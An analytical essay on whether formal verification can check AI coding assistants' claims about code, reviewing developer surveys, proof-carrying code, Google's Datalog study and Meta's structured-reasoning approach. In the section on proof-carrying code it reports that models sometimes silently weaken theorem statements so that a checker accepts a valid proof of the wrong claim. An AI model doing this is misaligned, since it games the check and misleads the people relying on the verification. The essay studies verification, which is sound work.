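# Can formal checking make AI claims about code reliable enough to replace human confirmation?

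## Why answers about code need checking, and what a formal check does

Formal checking, or formal verification, uses logical rules to test a precisely stated claim mechanically. For decades it was mostly limited to research projects and a few critical programs, such as operating-system kernels and compilers, because specialists needed years to write the proofs. It now has a new use in checking what AI assistants say about code. These assistants, which are programs built on large language models, write code, explain existing code and comment on proposed changes. In doing so they make code claims, which are statements about a program such as "this value can never be null" or "this change fixes the bug". The claims are often true, but when a false one would have serious consequences, a person has to decide whether a claim is true before relying on it. This human confirmation takes up some of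 the time that the assistant saves. How much of it formal checking can replace depends on what a check covers and what it assumes.

Consider a small function in the programming language C:

```c
char read_at(char *x, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len) return x[index];
    return 0;
}
```

Here x is a buffer, a stretch of memory that holds len characters. The function returns the character at position index, or 0 if index is too large. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, a 2025 study from Google, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked an assistant whether the read x[index] in such a function is safe. In one run, the assistant reasoned that the code compares index with len before it reads, which rules out a read beyond the buffer. This reasoning is plausible but wrong, because an index of −1 also passes the comparison, and the program then reads the memory before the buffer.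 The pointer x may also be null, which means that it points to no buffer. In other runs, the assistant noticed both dangers.

Sistla and colleagues write that such slips keep an assistant from being useful for three tasks: helping an engineer understand an unfamiliar codebase, helping with code review (the inspection of a proposed change before it joins the shared code), and making sure that generated code meets a requirement, such as fixing a bug. All three uses are already routine. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 78% of respondents said that their team or company uses AI to explain existing code, 55% to review code and 90% to help develop new code. To catch the slips, Sistla and colleagues translate the assistant's explanation into logical facts and test those.

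### How far developers trust AI code, and how often they check it

Sonar surveyed 1,149 software professionals in October 2025. It sells code-checking software, so it benefits commercially if the gap between trust and checking looks wide. Its headline figure is that 96% of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but this counts everyone who did not "completely agree" with a statement of trust, including people who agreed somewhat. Only 48% completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Sixty-one percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, which may be one reason checking is slow. Also, 38% said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's, while 27% said it takes less.

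Those answers are more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, asked 14,304 people about their trust in AI output. The largest group, 48.0%, trust it when they can easily verify it. Another 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and the same share trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trust it for important decisions, while 12.3% do not trust it for most work.

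Most teams still check AI code by reading it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the trade publication LeadDev, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI code before merging it into the shared code. This is consistent with Sonar's 48%, because Sonar asked about developers checking their own AI-assisted work, while LeadDev asked about the later review. However, only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 58% said that they grasp the intent but not every detail. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents.

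Reviewers also report stricter standards for AI code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about changes by people and changes by AI. The share reporting high initial trust was 52.7% for human changes and 15.5% for AI changes, while the share who would block a change when some uncertainty remained was 19.4% for human changes and 43.9% for AI changes. Practitioners were most often satisfied with an AI change after reasoning through the critical cases themselves (55.2%, against 28.5% for human changes), which is a laborious form of human confirmation.

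What people do can differ from what they report, though. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) describes something similar that Christian Kästner, a professor of software engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, saw in class. An AI assistant proposed a confident, elaborate and completely broken fix for a security flaw, and some 80% of the students lost points because they believed it. One class is thin evidence, but it agrees with the experiment, and both suggest that human confirmation is an imperfect check. A formal method therefore only has to be more reliable than real human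 reviewers.

### The parts of a formal check

To check the claim about read_at formally, somebody first has to say what "safe" means. A specification is a precise, machine-readable statement of what a program must do. For this function it could be: given a buffer of len characters, the function reads position i only if 0 ≤ i < len. Next comes a formal model, a mathematical description of the program about which a tool can prove things. The model here is short. If index < len, the function makes one read, at position index; otherwise it makes none. Put the two together and the claim "the read is safe" becomes a statement of arithmetic:

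for all integers index and all len ≥ 0: if index < len, then 0 ≤ index < len.

The statement is false for index = −1 and len = 8, so no valid proof of it exists. Suppose the programmer changes the condition to "0 <= index && index < len", where the two ampersands mean "and". The statement becomes "if 0 ≤ index and index < len, then 0 ≤ index < len", and its proof takes one step, because the conclusion repeats the condition. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and rules. With the usual 32-bit integers, the proof covers all 2⁶⁴ combinations of index and len, about 18 quintillion, while a test covers only some of them.

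The proof holds in practice only if several things that nobody has proved are also correct. The compiler must translate the C code correctly into machine instructions, the processor must execute them correctly, the checker must work, and whoever calls the function must pass a buffer of len characters. These unproved assumptions are called the trusted base. Engineers can shrink it by proving parts of it correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on a verified compiler, gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose correctness proof took about three person-years. The essay argues that with such a compiler, a user needs to trust only the specification and the proof checker. This is nearly right, but the user must also trust the hardware.

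Every formal assurance therefore depends on three links, and each can break while the other two hold.

- The specification must match the intent. A function that ignores its inputs and always returns 0 never reads outside the buffer, so it satisfies the specification above perfectly. It is useless to anyone who wanted the character. A specification is faithful if it means what the person asked for.
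- The model must match the program. Suppose the programmer writes the upper test as "index + 1 <= len". In ordinary arithmetic this is the same as index < len. In C the sum can overflow when index is the largest 32-bit integer, and on a machine where the result wraps round to a large negative number the test passes and the read goes wildly astray. A proof about ideal integers would miss it. A model is faithful if it behaves as the real program does.
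- The checker must accept only valid proofs. If a bug lets through a proof that 0 = 1, then under the usual rules of logic every other statement follows, including the safety of the original, broken function.

### What a check approves and what it leaves to people

A check is sound if, given its assumptions, it never approves a false claim. Soundness alone doesn't make a check useful, since a check that approves nothing is sound. Usefulness also depends on precision, the share of approved claims that are true, and recall, the share of true claims that the check approves, which is zero for a check that approves nothing.

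No automatic check can have both perfect soundness and perfect recall for every program. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program ever reads outside a buffer. Take any program P, and build a second program that runs P inside an interpreter that never makes such a read itself, then deliberately makes one after P ends. The second program reads outside a buffer exactly when P stops, so the tool could be used to decide whether P stops, which Turing proved impossible. Henry Rice extended the result in the 1950s to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

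A sound automatic check that always finishes must therefore return "don't know" for some true claims. This limit applies to a single method meant to work for all programs. For a particular program, a person or a model may well find a proof, and checking a finished proof is routine computation. In practice, "don't know" also covers many claims that somebody could prove with more time, a better tool or a clearer specification.

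If a check approves a share s of N claims with precision p, people must still confirm the other (1 − s)N claims, and s(1 − p)N of the approved claims are false. In an invented example, an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are true, and a check approves 600 of them, 588 correctly. Then s is 0.6, p is 0.98, and recall is 588 out of 800, or 73.5%. The check approves 12 false claims and leaves 400 claims for people to confirm. Of those 400, 188 are false, or 47%, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

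Precision in this formula has to count a claim as true only if it is true of the running program, in the sense the person intended. A check with flawless logic can still let errors through if the specification doesn't match what the person meant or the model doesn't match the program. The formula also counts only claims, so it omits the time people spend writing or reading specifications, which for a short function can take longer than reading the code.

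### Proof-carrying code and the argument about hallucinations

The idea of accepting work from an untrusted source when it comes with a proof is much older than language models. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to operating systems, where an application may supply code to run inside the kernel, the core program that controls the machine. A mistake in that code could crash everything else on the machine. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes the method in more detail.

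The code consumer, here the kernel's side, publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and the conditions for each. The code producer writes the program and computes a logical formula, called the verification condition, from the code and the policy. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer then proves the formula, which is the hard part, and ships the proof with the code. The consumer computes the same formula from the policy and the code it received, and runs a small, fast validator on the proof. If the proof passes, the code can run any number of times without further safety checks.

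The consumer doesn't have to trust the code's producer. A digital signature establishes who made the code, but as Necula points out, trusted people also make errors and occasionally act maliciously. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes validation fail, and in the few cases where validation still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The consumer still has to trust the validator's implementation and the soundness of the policy.

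Safety here is a narrow property. One of Necula's case studies is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The proof guarantees that the routine accesses only valid memory and that, if it finishes, it returns an integer. The policy doesn't require that integer to be the sum. This is enough to protect a host system, but it would not establish a claim such as "this change fixes the bug".

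The scheme carries over to AI almost unchanged, with the model as the untrusted producer. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) describes a process in which the user provides a formal specification, the AI generates code and a proof, and the compiler verifies the proof. Language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident falsehoods, which is a serious defect in most work. In the essay *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that this does not matter in proof writing, "because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof" and the model has to try again. Kleppmann's bolder conclusion is that developers could then skip reading AI-generated code, much as they now skip reading the machine code that a compiler produces.

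Formal proof used to be too expensive for most software, because the bugs cost less than the work of proving the code correct. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or by Kleppmann's account about half a person-day for each line of the kernel. The cost is now falling fast. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a 7,800-line compiler proof that an AI agent wrote in about four days. A comparable proof written by hand had taken several months. A person guided the agent when it got stuck but wrote none of the proof code.

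Kleppmann cautions that as proving becomes automatic, the difficulty moves to the specification, because someone still has to know that the proved properties are the ones they cared about. Models could help translate between ordinary language and formal specifications, and Kleppmann considers the risk of losing something in that translation manageable. Khachaturov is more guarded, and notes that performance, usability and security against unknown attacks are difficult or impossible to formalise.

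The reservation limits the argument more than the essay's optimism suggests. A checker makes hallucinations in a proof harmless, but it cannot catch one in the statement being proved. In Necula's scheme, the consumer wrote the safety policy once, for every program that might arrive. A claim about what a particular function should compute needs its own specification, and if the model writes that too, the untrusted producer chooses what its code is checked against. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes "silently weaken theorem statements to make them easier to prove". The checker then accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, and experiments on machine-written specifications have found that this is not rare.

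## Google's study: checking an assistant's explanation with logic rules

A proof checker needs a precise statement, but an assistant usually answers a question about code in a few paragraphs of English. In September 2025, Sistla and colleagues proposed using a language model to turn the explanation into logical facts and a logic engine to test whether the conclusion follows from them. Their experiments show that this can work on real code, but the system does not test whether the facts are true of the program, which is a large gap.

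The assistant in the study is a Gemini model with two tools, one that prints a file and one that searches the codebase. The model calls the tools until it has enough information or reaches a limit. The system then treats everything the model wrote during this process as the explanation.

### How the explanations go wrong

Sistla and colleagues read the assistant's answers by hand and sorted the errors into three kinds. One is a wrong belief about what the code does. This loop, slightly simplified from the study, looks for a character in a string:

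```cpp
unsigned len = strlen(str);
for (unsigned i = start; str[i] != 0 && i < len; i++) {
    if (str[i] == goal) return i;
}
```

The function strlen counts the characters before the zero that marks the end of the string. The assistant was asked whether the read str[i] is safe, assuming that str is not null and ends properly. In several runs it answered yes, reasoning that the test i < len keeps i within the string. But C++ evaluates the left side of && first, so the program reads str[i] before it compares i with len. If a caller passes a large enough value for start, the program reads beyond the string.

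The paper gives the condition for the fault as start ≥ len, which is off by one. When start equals len, the program reads the closing zero, which is part of the string, and the loop ends. The program reads past the end only when start > len, as stated in an answer that the paper prints as correct. The mistake doesn't affect the study's results, but it shows that experts also misstate claims about a few lines of code.

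The other two kinds of error are leaving out cases, as the assistant did when it overlooked a negative index in read_at, and guessing what a library function does. In one pair of programs, the first runs a block if session_input.has_value() is true, and the second runs it if IsEmpty(session_input) is false. The assistant called the programs equivalent because functions with such names are normally opposites. It gave the same answer after the researchers showed it both definitions, in which has_value returns a stored flag and IsEmpty tests whether the message has a size of zero bytes. The functions aren't opposites, because a message can be present and still have size zero, for instance if none of its fields are filled in. The first program then runs the block and the second skips it.

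An assistant may guess like this when it hasn't seen the relevant code. *CRQBench* (Dinella, Chandra and Maniatis, 2024) turned comments from real code reviews into 100 questions about C++ code, such as whether an error code can take a value other than two named ones. A person worked out each answer from the code and the reviewers' discussion. GPT-4, which saw only the surrounding function, got 65 right. Missing context, such as the definition of a called function, caused 25 of its 35 errors. Gaps in its knowledge of C++ caused five, and faulty logic caused the other five. The assistant in the Google study can search for missing context, though it doesn't always do so.

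Dinella and colleagues also found that only 20% of the review comments they sampled at Google, and 35% on GitHub, required reasoning about what the code does. The rest suggested changes to style or structure, or discussed what the code was supposed to do. Even a perfect checker of explanations would therefore cover only a minority of review comments.

### Two conditions, of which the study checks one

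Sistla and colleagues have the assistant explain its answer, then check the explanation with logic rules. A second language model could judge the explanation instead, but it might hallucinate too. A formal tool could also answer the question from the start, but formal analysis of a large codebase tends to be conservative, so it warns of many things that cannot happen, and it often needs the project's build files and other set-up. A language model works directly on the source code and is good at quickly picking out the few lines that matter.

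*Imandra CodeLogician* (2026), a paper from the company that makes the tool, takes the opposite approach. The language model translates the code into a formal model, and a reasoning engine works out the answers from that model. The engine's reasoning is exact, but an answer can be wrong if the translation differs from the code.

Sistla and colleagues state their own method as two implications:

CodeSemantics ⇒ AgentClaims

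AgentClaims ⇒ VerificationCondition

CodeSemantics is a formal model of what the code does. AgentClaims is the assistant's explanation, rewritten as logical facts. VerificationCondition is a specification of what the explanation must establish, for example that an unset value reaches a line that uses it. If both implications hold, the code satisfies the specification for the reasons the assistant gave.

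The study checks only the second implication. Sistla and colleagues leave the first to future work and suggest using CodeQL, a tool that turns a codebase into a database people can query. Checking the second implication shows that the conclusion follows from the claims, but not that the claims are true. Suppose an assistant explains that read_at is safe because every caller passes a valid buffer and an index between 0 and len − 1. The argument is valid, but if one caller passes −1, it doesn't show that read_at is safe.

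Someone also has to write the verification condition. This is easy for memory errors, where one condition covers every error of the same type. But there is no ready-made condition for the question "Does this change fix the bug?", and the paper assumes the user will supply one.

### Facts and rules in Datalog

For the logic, the study uses Datalog, a simple language made of facts and rules, and an engine for it called Soufflé. The paper explains the idea with a five-line program, given here with other variable names, in which the function output should only ever receive zero:

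```
1. int first = 0;
2. int second = 2;
3. output(second);
4. int third = first;
5. output(third);
```

The assistant's claims about this program become five facts, one for each line. The last number in each fact is the line number:

```
defZero("first", 1).
defNonZero("second", 2).
outputFn("second", 3).
copy("third", "first", 4).
outputFn("third", 5).
```

People write the rules in advance, and the same rules serve every program of this type. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". With one name shortened, they are:

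```
defZero(x, l)    :- copy(x, y, l), defZero(y, l1), l1 < l.
defNonZero(x, l) :- copy(x, y, l), defNonZero(y, l1), l1 < l.
nonZeroInput(x)  :- outputFn(x, l), defNonZero(x, l1), l1 < l.
isUnsafe()       :- outputFn(x, _), nonZeroInput(x).
```

Soufflé applies the rules until they produce no new facts. Line 4 copies the variable first into third, and first was set to zero on line 1, so the top rule gives defZero("third", 4). The call on line 5 is therefore harmless. Line 3 passes second to output, and second became non-zero on line 2, so the rule for nonZeroInput gives nonZeroInput("second"). The bottom rule then gives isUnsafe(), which is correct.

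Suppose the model mistakenly writes defZero("second", 2) for line 2. No rule can then produce isUnsafe(), so the program passes as safe even though Soufflé applies every rule correctly. Leaving out the fact about line 2 has the same effect, because Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false.

### Explaining uninitialised memory

The first experiment concerned uninitialised variables, which a program reads before anything has given them a value. Google's MemorySanitizer detects such reads while a program runs and reports where they happened. The assistant received one of these reports and had to explain the root cause. The existence of the bug was therefore certain from the start, which makes this an easier task than most questions about code. An explanation counts as verified if its facts satisfy this condition:

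there are x, y and places p, q such that uninitialized(x, p) and flow(x, p, y, q) and use(y, q).

In words, some expression x has no value at p, its content travels to y at q, and the program uses y there.

Three further calls to a language model turn the explanation into facts. One finds any source code the explanation refers to but doesn't include. Another extracts a trace, which is an ordered list of code lines with notes on how data moves between them. The last translates the trace into Datalog, using a fixed vocabulary of eight kinds of fact. In the paper's example, an audio program allocates a buffer named data_ on line 375 of one file without filling it, and an encoder reads it under the name buffer on line 2538 of another. The model wrote about a dozen facts for this bug, but three are enough to satisfy the condition: data_ is uninitialised at line 375, data_ flows to buffer at line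 2538, and line 2538 uses buffer. The flow fact links data_ to buffer directly, so the facts about the steps in between don't affect the verdict.

The researchers picked 20 such bugs at random from internal Google projects and ran the assistant, on Gemini 2.0 Flash, five times on each. People then judged 88 of the 100 explanations to be valid. The check approved none of the 12 invalid ones, and how many of the valid ones it approved depended on the extraction:

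| How the model extracted the facts | Approved | Share of the 88 valid explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one pass | 18 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, five passes merged | 36 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one pass | 27 | 31% |

Sistla and colleagues found that the model often omitted facts that were plainly there in the explanation and the trace. These omissions, rather than the logic, account for most of the low recall. They also explain why repeating the extraction doubled the yield and why a stronger model did better in a single pass.

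The check saves a modest amount of human confirmation. With the best of the three settings, a person still has to review 64 of the 100 explanations, and finds 52 valid and 12 invalid. Someone who accepted all 100 unchecked would have been right 88% of the time. The paper's more favourable headline number is that the check approved at least one of the five explanations for 13 of the 20 bugs. A team that needs only one good explanation per bug could run the assistant five times on each, use an approved explanation for those 13 bugs and investigate the other seven by hand. This would take many more model calls.

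### Is the precision really perfect?

Sistla and colleagues write that their verifier has "perfect precision and low recall". In the experiment, people judged all 36 explanations it approved to be valid. But the experiment included only 12 invalid explanations, and a verifier that wrongly approves 22% of invalid explanations would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 12. The real uncertainty is larger, since five explanations of the same bug are not independent tests.

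A more serious problem is that the condition checks only whether facts of certain kinds exist, so an invented fact can satisfy it. If the model writes that a variable is uninitialised when a constructor has set it, and adds a matching flow and use, the answer is "yes". The vocabulary includes a fact for "this variable has an initialiser", but the published condition doesn't mention it, so the answer would still be "yes" if both contradictory facts were present. The condition also doesn't require the use to be the one that MemorySanitizer reported, so a chain of facts about some other variable would pass.

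Merging five extractions makes this worse. The paper calls the merging "sound for all practical purposes", on the grounds that each pass only adds missing facts and the formal check will catch any inconsistencies. However, an additional fact can never make a condition of this form fail, so each further pass can turn a "don't know" into a "yes" but never the reverse. If one pass wrongly marks a variable as uninitialised and another supplies the flow, the merged facts can form a chain that no single pass contained.

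The check may also approve something other than what the assistant wrote. The model that extracts the trace has instructions to fill in missing links from the code, since the explanation may skip details. This is sensible if the aim is to find the root cause, but it also means that an incomplete explanation can pass because of steps the extracting model added.

The check is sound if the facts are true, but a person would still want to confirm those facts. The perfect score therefore measures how rarely Gemini invented a harmful fact on these 20 bugs, and doesn't guarantee a correct result on the next one.

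### Comparing two pieces of code

The second experiment asked whether two versions of a piece of code are equivalent. Sistla and colleagues define program equivalence by the final state: if both versions start in the same state and end normally, every watched variable in one must have an equivalent variable in the other when they finish, and vice versa. Writing W₁ and W₂ for the watched variables of the two programs, the condition is:

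(∀x ∈ W₁ ∃y ∈ W₂: equiv(x, y)) and (∀y ∈ W₂ ∃x ∈ W₁: equiv(x, y)).

This is stricter than asking whether any outside observer could tell the versions apart, since a watched variable may never influence the output.

The rules decide equiv by comparing where each value comes from, which conditions control its assignment and which operations produce it. They identify functions only by name, so if one version sets d to foo(a) and the other sets it to bar(a), the two values of d count as different even if foo and bar do the same thing.

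The facts come from a different source than in the first experiment. Here the assistant collects the relevant code and gives a verdict with an explanation, but the next model call, the formaliser, writes its facts from the code, not the explanation. The logic engine derives its own verdict from those facts, and the researchers compare it with the assistant's. This part of the study therefore compares two readings of the same code, one in prose and one in Datalog, and doesn't test the steps of the assistant's argument. A single pass of the formaliser was often incomplete. On seven of the 20 pairs, at least one of three runs had too few facts to produce a verdict. With up to five passes, every run produced one.

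Twelve of the pairs came from CRQBench. Seven came from changes that C code needs before a compiler can check its array bounds, and the researchers wrote one themselves. They picked all 20 by hand, 15 of them because their vocabulary of facts was rich enough for the comparison. Both the assistant and the formaliser ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results, reassembled from the paper's tables, were:

| True relation | Assistant's verdict | Logic check's verdict | Pairs |
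|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 3 |
| Equivalent | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 2 |
| Different | Equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |
| Different | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | 6 |

(The paper's running text counts seven pairs in the last group, but its tables and percentages only add up with six.)

The assistant was wrong on eight pairs. The check caught six of these errors and missed the other two. It also confirmed nine of the assistant's correct answers and wrongly rejected three. The check's "equivalent" verdicts were right 3 times out of 3, and its "not equivalent" verdicts were right 12 times out of 17.

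The check caught six of the assistant's eight errors, but a rule that always answered "not equivalent" would have caught the same six, because in each case the assistant had wrongly called two versions equivalent. The check is useful only when its verdict is "equivalent", which it was for three of the eight pairs that really were equivalent. Three correct verdicts are far too few to estimate precision. A cautious team could rely on the answers where the assistant and the check agree. Their verdicts matched on 11 pairs and were right on nine of those, or 82%, compared with 60% for the assistant alone. People would have to review the other nine pairs.

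Individual cases show why the check is cautious. It flagged has_value and IsEmpty because their names differ, but it has no information about what the functions do, so it would also reject a harmless replacement of one function by another. It also rejected a correct rewrite of a switch statement as an if-else chain, because its vocabulary couldn't express how the tested variable relates to the individual cases.

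In one of the array-bounds examples, the check found a real difference in logic. The old code requests memory for a cache and records the size only if the request succeeds. The new code records the size before the request, so the stored values differ after a failure. The assistant had noticed this but assumed that the calling code would handle it. As printed in the paper, the versions also differ when the request succeeds, since one stores size and the other stores 2 to the power of size, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

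The researchers' example swaps the two tests in the string loop above, so that i < len comes first. This removes the memory error, and the check reported a difference because the conditions now control each other in a different order. But whenever both loops end normally, they leave the same values behind, so they are equivalent under the study's definition. The rules and the definition disagree here, and this time the rules give the answer engineers would want.

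Both shared mistakes came from missing code. In one, the old code calls `fetcher.value()->Fetch(request)` and the new code calls `fetcher->Fetch(request)`, which does the same thing. The assistant never looked up the function `value`, concluded that the versions differ, and passed the same incomplete code to the formaliser. Missing context had caused 25 of GPT-4's 35 errors on CRQBench, and a check that relies on the code the assistant selected is unlikely to detect that something is missing.

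### Checking the premises as well

A system could use a tool like CodeQL to look up each fact in a database built from the code. For the audio bug, it could easily confirm that line 2538 uses buffer. Confirming that data flows there from line 375 is harder, because the tool has to approximate what pointers refer to and which functions call which. Confirming that data_ is uninitialised is hardest, because the tool would have to show that nothing on the way sets the value. Even so, the lookup would immediately expose facts about the wrong line or variable. It would also bring back some of the set-up and caution of formal analysis that Sistla and colleagues wanted to avoid.

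*VulnSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. The system judges the warnings, many of them false alarms, that automatic bug finders give for C and C++ projects. It covers five types of defect, including uninitialised memory. The model, GPT-5.5, has to state why a warning is right or wrong and name the relations in the code that its reason depends on. The system then checks whether each relation exists by querying a graph of the program, built with a tool called Joern. If any relation is missing or unclear, the statement doesn't count, and without a valid statement the verdict is "uncertain".

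One example is a warning that part of a data structure may be uninitialised, although a helper function sets it up. The model classifies the helper's work as sufficient. A lookup in the graph confirms that the helper receives this structure and passes on the part in question. The lookup would fail if the model had referred to the wrong structure.

Across 187 warnings with known answers, the system dismissed 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. To isolate the effect of the lookup, Chen and colleagues switched it off on 48 warnings about the image library libtiff, 43 of which were false alarms. The system then accepted 14 false alarms as real, up from 4. This is the best available evidence that checking premises matters, though it comes from a single small collection. Even with the lookup on, four of the eight libtiff warnings that the system accepted were false alarms. An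 older method that lets the same model judge warnings without such a lookup did nearly as well overall, dismissing 86 of the 97 false alarms.

Errors remain because relations in the code support only part of an argument. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model can misinterpret the code even if every relation it names exists. The graph can confirm that a helper receives a buffer, but not that the buffer is large enough. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit. Its system builds on the structured certificates of *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), a Meta study in which the assistant fills in a fixed template. The system's software confirms that each cited file and line exists, but this doesn't establish that the assistant's reading follows from the cited code. Only behaviour that the software has reproduced by running the program receives the highest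 grade of evidence.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives the model less to decide. The model writes a small program that supplies the missing context for a suspicious piece of C code, such as the inputs it receives. Frama-C, an established C analyser, then examines the two together, and the warning stands unless Frama-C can rule the error out. The model can no longer dismiss a warning by asserting something about the code, but it could still write a program that omits the conditions that would trigger the error. The system therefore tests the program first, for instance by confirming that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation.

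There is also evidence that a premise check sometimes has no false premises to catch. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had a DeepSeek model predict the output of short Python programs step by step, and tested 1,257 of the claims it made along the way. None of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. The few errors concerned values during a particular run, such as the length of a list. When the model looked for vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions, its statements about individual lines were again almost always correct. It failed by overlooking things and by misjudging what the facts meant. This is compatible with the libtiff result, because Liu and Gao showed the model one function at a time, while warnings in a real project often depend on relations across several files.

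The same study casts doubt on the alternative of giving the model an analyser's facts in advance. True notes from an analyser improved the model's accuracy by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Notes falsely stating that a safety check existed lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. When Liu and Gao had the model test each note against the code in a separate step, it recovered 12 points, although a second model gained less.

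### What newer models change

The Gemini models in the Google study are old, and newer ones would make fewer of these mistakes. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if short Python programs remain equivalent after one to five mechanical changes. The best model judged 99.69% of the pairs correctly and the weakest 55.49%. But a correct verdict didn't always come with an understanding of the change, since one model judged 94.71% of the pairs correctly and named the change responsible for a difference in only 54.44% of cases. The programs are self-contained, so the benchmark doesn't test models on the unread library functions and missing context that misled Gemini.

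Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested recent models and closed the gap that Sistla and colleagues had left, though only for two small programming languages made for the purpose. The model has to write its argument as a series of precise claims that if a certain relation holds between the two programs' variables before a pair of code fragments runs, another relation holds afterwards. A solver tests each claim against the definition of the language, and a separate checker tests whether the claims form a proof. Together, these checks cover both of the Google study's implications.

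One example in the study compares a loop that computes a row of pixels in a fractal image with an optimised version. Opus-5.5 correctly answered that the two are equivalent, but its explanation claimed that the variables x and y have the same values in both versions at the start of every pass through the outer loop. This is false, because the original resets them at the end of each pixel and the optimised version resets them only at the start of the next. In a sample run, x and y were 0 and 0 at that point in the original, but 5 and 0 in the optimised version. A person reading the explanation could easily miss the error, since the conclusion is right and the argument looks plausible. When Opus-5.5 had to write a checkable proof, it replaced the claim with a correct one that distinguishes three cases, and the proof passed.

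Wang and colleagues gave five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs. In free prose, every model reached the correct verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. On the first attempt, each model wrote acceptable proofs for between 36% and 94% of them. When the models could revise their proofs after the checker identified the failed step, the overall share rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models exceeded 97%. Sistla and colleagues had suggested such feedback as a next step.

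A model may leave a claim unproved for the solver to settle, so acceptance alone doesn't show how much of a proof is the model's own work. On the 146 pairs that both GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna proved, such claims covered 7% of the program statements for Sol and 77% for Luna. This hardly matters to a user if the solver confirms the claims, but it would matter in a language that has no such solver.

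The two kinds of failure also occurred separately. When models judged their own claims, they accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted, so an argument can contain false premises that its author considers true. A check of the argument alone, like the one at Google, would have passed any false premise that fit the argument. GPT-6-Luna also connected true claims wrongly, in 14.3% of the first attempts where the solver had confirmed all its assumptions. A check of the premises alone would have passed those attempts.

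Wang and colleagues prove that their way of combining claims is sound if the solver and the rules for each language are sound. This proof is a much firmer basis for precision than 36 approvals without an error. Its guarantee depends on a complete formal definition of the language, which is short for a language with only assignments, conditions and loops. The questions in CRQBench concern C++ code with pointers, macros and calls into large libraries. Checking answers about such code this way would first require a faithful formal model of everything the answers depend on.

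## Meta's study: structured arguments without a proof checker

Most repositories have no formal model, and a single web application may combine two or three languages, a framework and dozens of libraries. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, published in March 2026, Shubham Ugare and Satish Chandra of Meta call it impractical to formalise all this for arbitrary code. Chandra had already tried the formal route as a co-author of the Google study. Ugare and Chandra also say that language models struggle with the exact syntax and proof steps that proof languages require. The AI-written compiler proof mentioned earlier shows that models have since become much better at this, but most repositories still have no formal model.

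Ugare and Chandra keep the argument in English but require it to follow a template. The assistant fills in the premises, the code traces and the conclusion. They call the method semi-formal reasoning and the completed template a certificate, although no program checks it.

### Equivalent modulo tests

Their main experiment concerns pairs of patches, which are sets of changes to existing code. Both patches in a pair try to fix the same bug, and the assistant has to decide whether they are equivalent. No method can decide this in general for all possible inputs, so the study uses a narrower definition. Two patches p and q are equivalent modulo tests if

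result(p, t) = result(q, t) for every test t in the repository's test suite,

where each result is either "pass" or "fail". The suite includes tests that fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards, and older tests that should keep passing.

Running the tests can settle this question, but Ugare and Chandra want to avoid that because training a coding model means judging huge numbers of patches, and every repository needs its own working environment. So their assistant may read the whole repository, including the tests, but may not run any of it. It may only run small separate scripts, for example to check how Python handles an unusual input.

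The usefulness of this definition depends on the quality of the tests. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that pairs programming tasks with formal verification, about a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed, so a flawed patch and a correct one can be equivalent modulo tests. Tests can also reject valid solutions. Meta's patches come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of some of the collection's difficult tasks, which found tests with this problem and signs that models had seen some of the tasks in training.

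### The template, and a function with a misleading name

For a pair of patches, the template asks the assistant to write down:

- the definition of equivalence modulo tests
- premises, which state what each patch changes and what the tests check
- for each relevant test, whether it passes with each patch, with a trace of the code as the reason
- a counterexample, meaning a test whose result differs, or an argument that none exists
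- a conclusion that follows from the definition.

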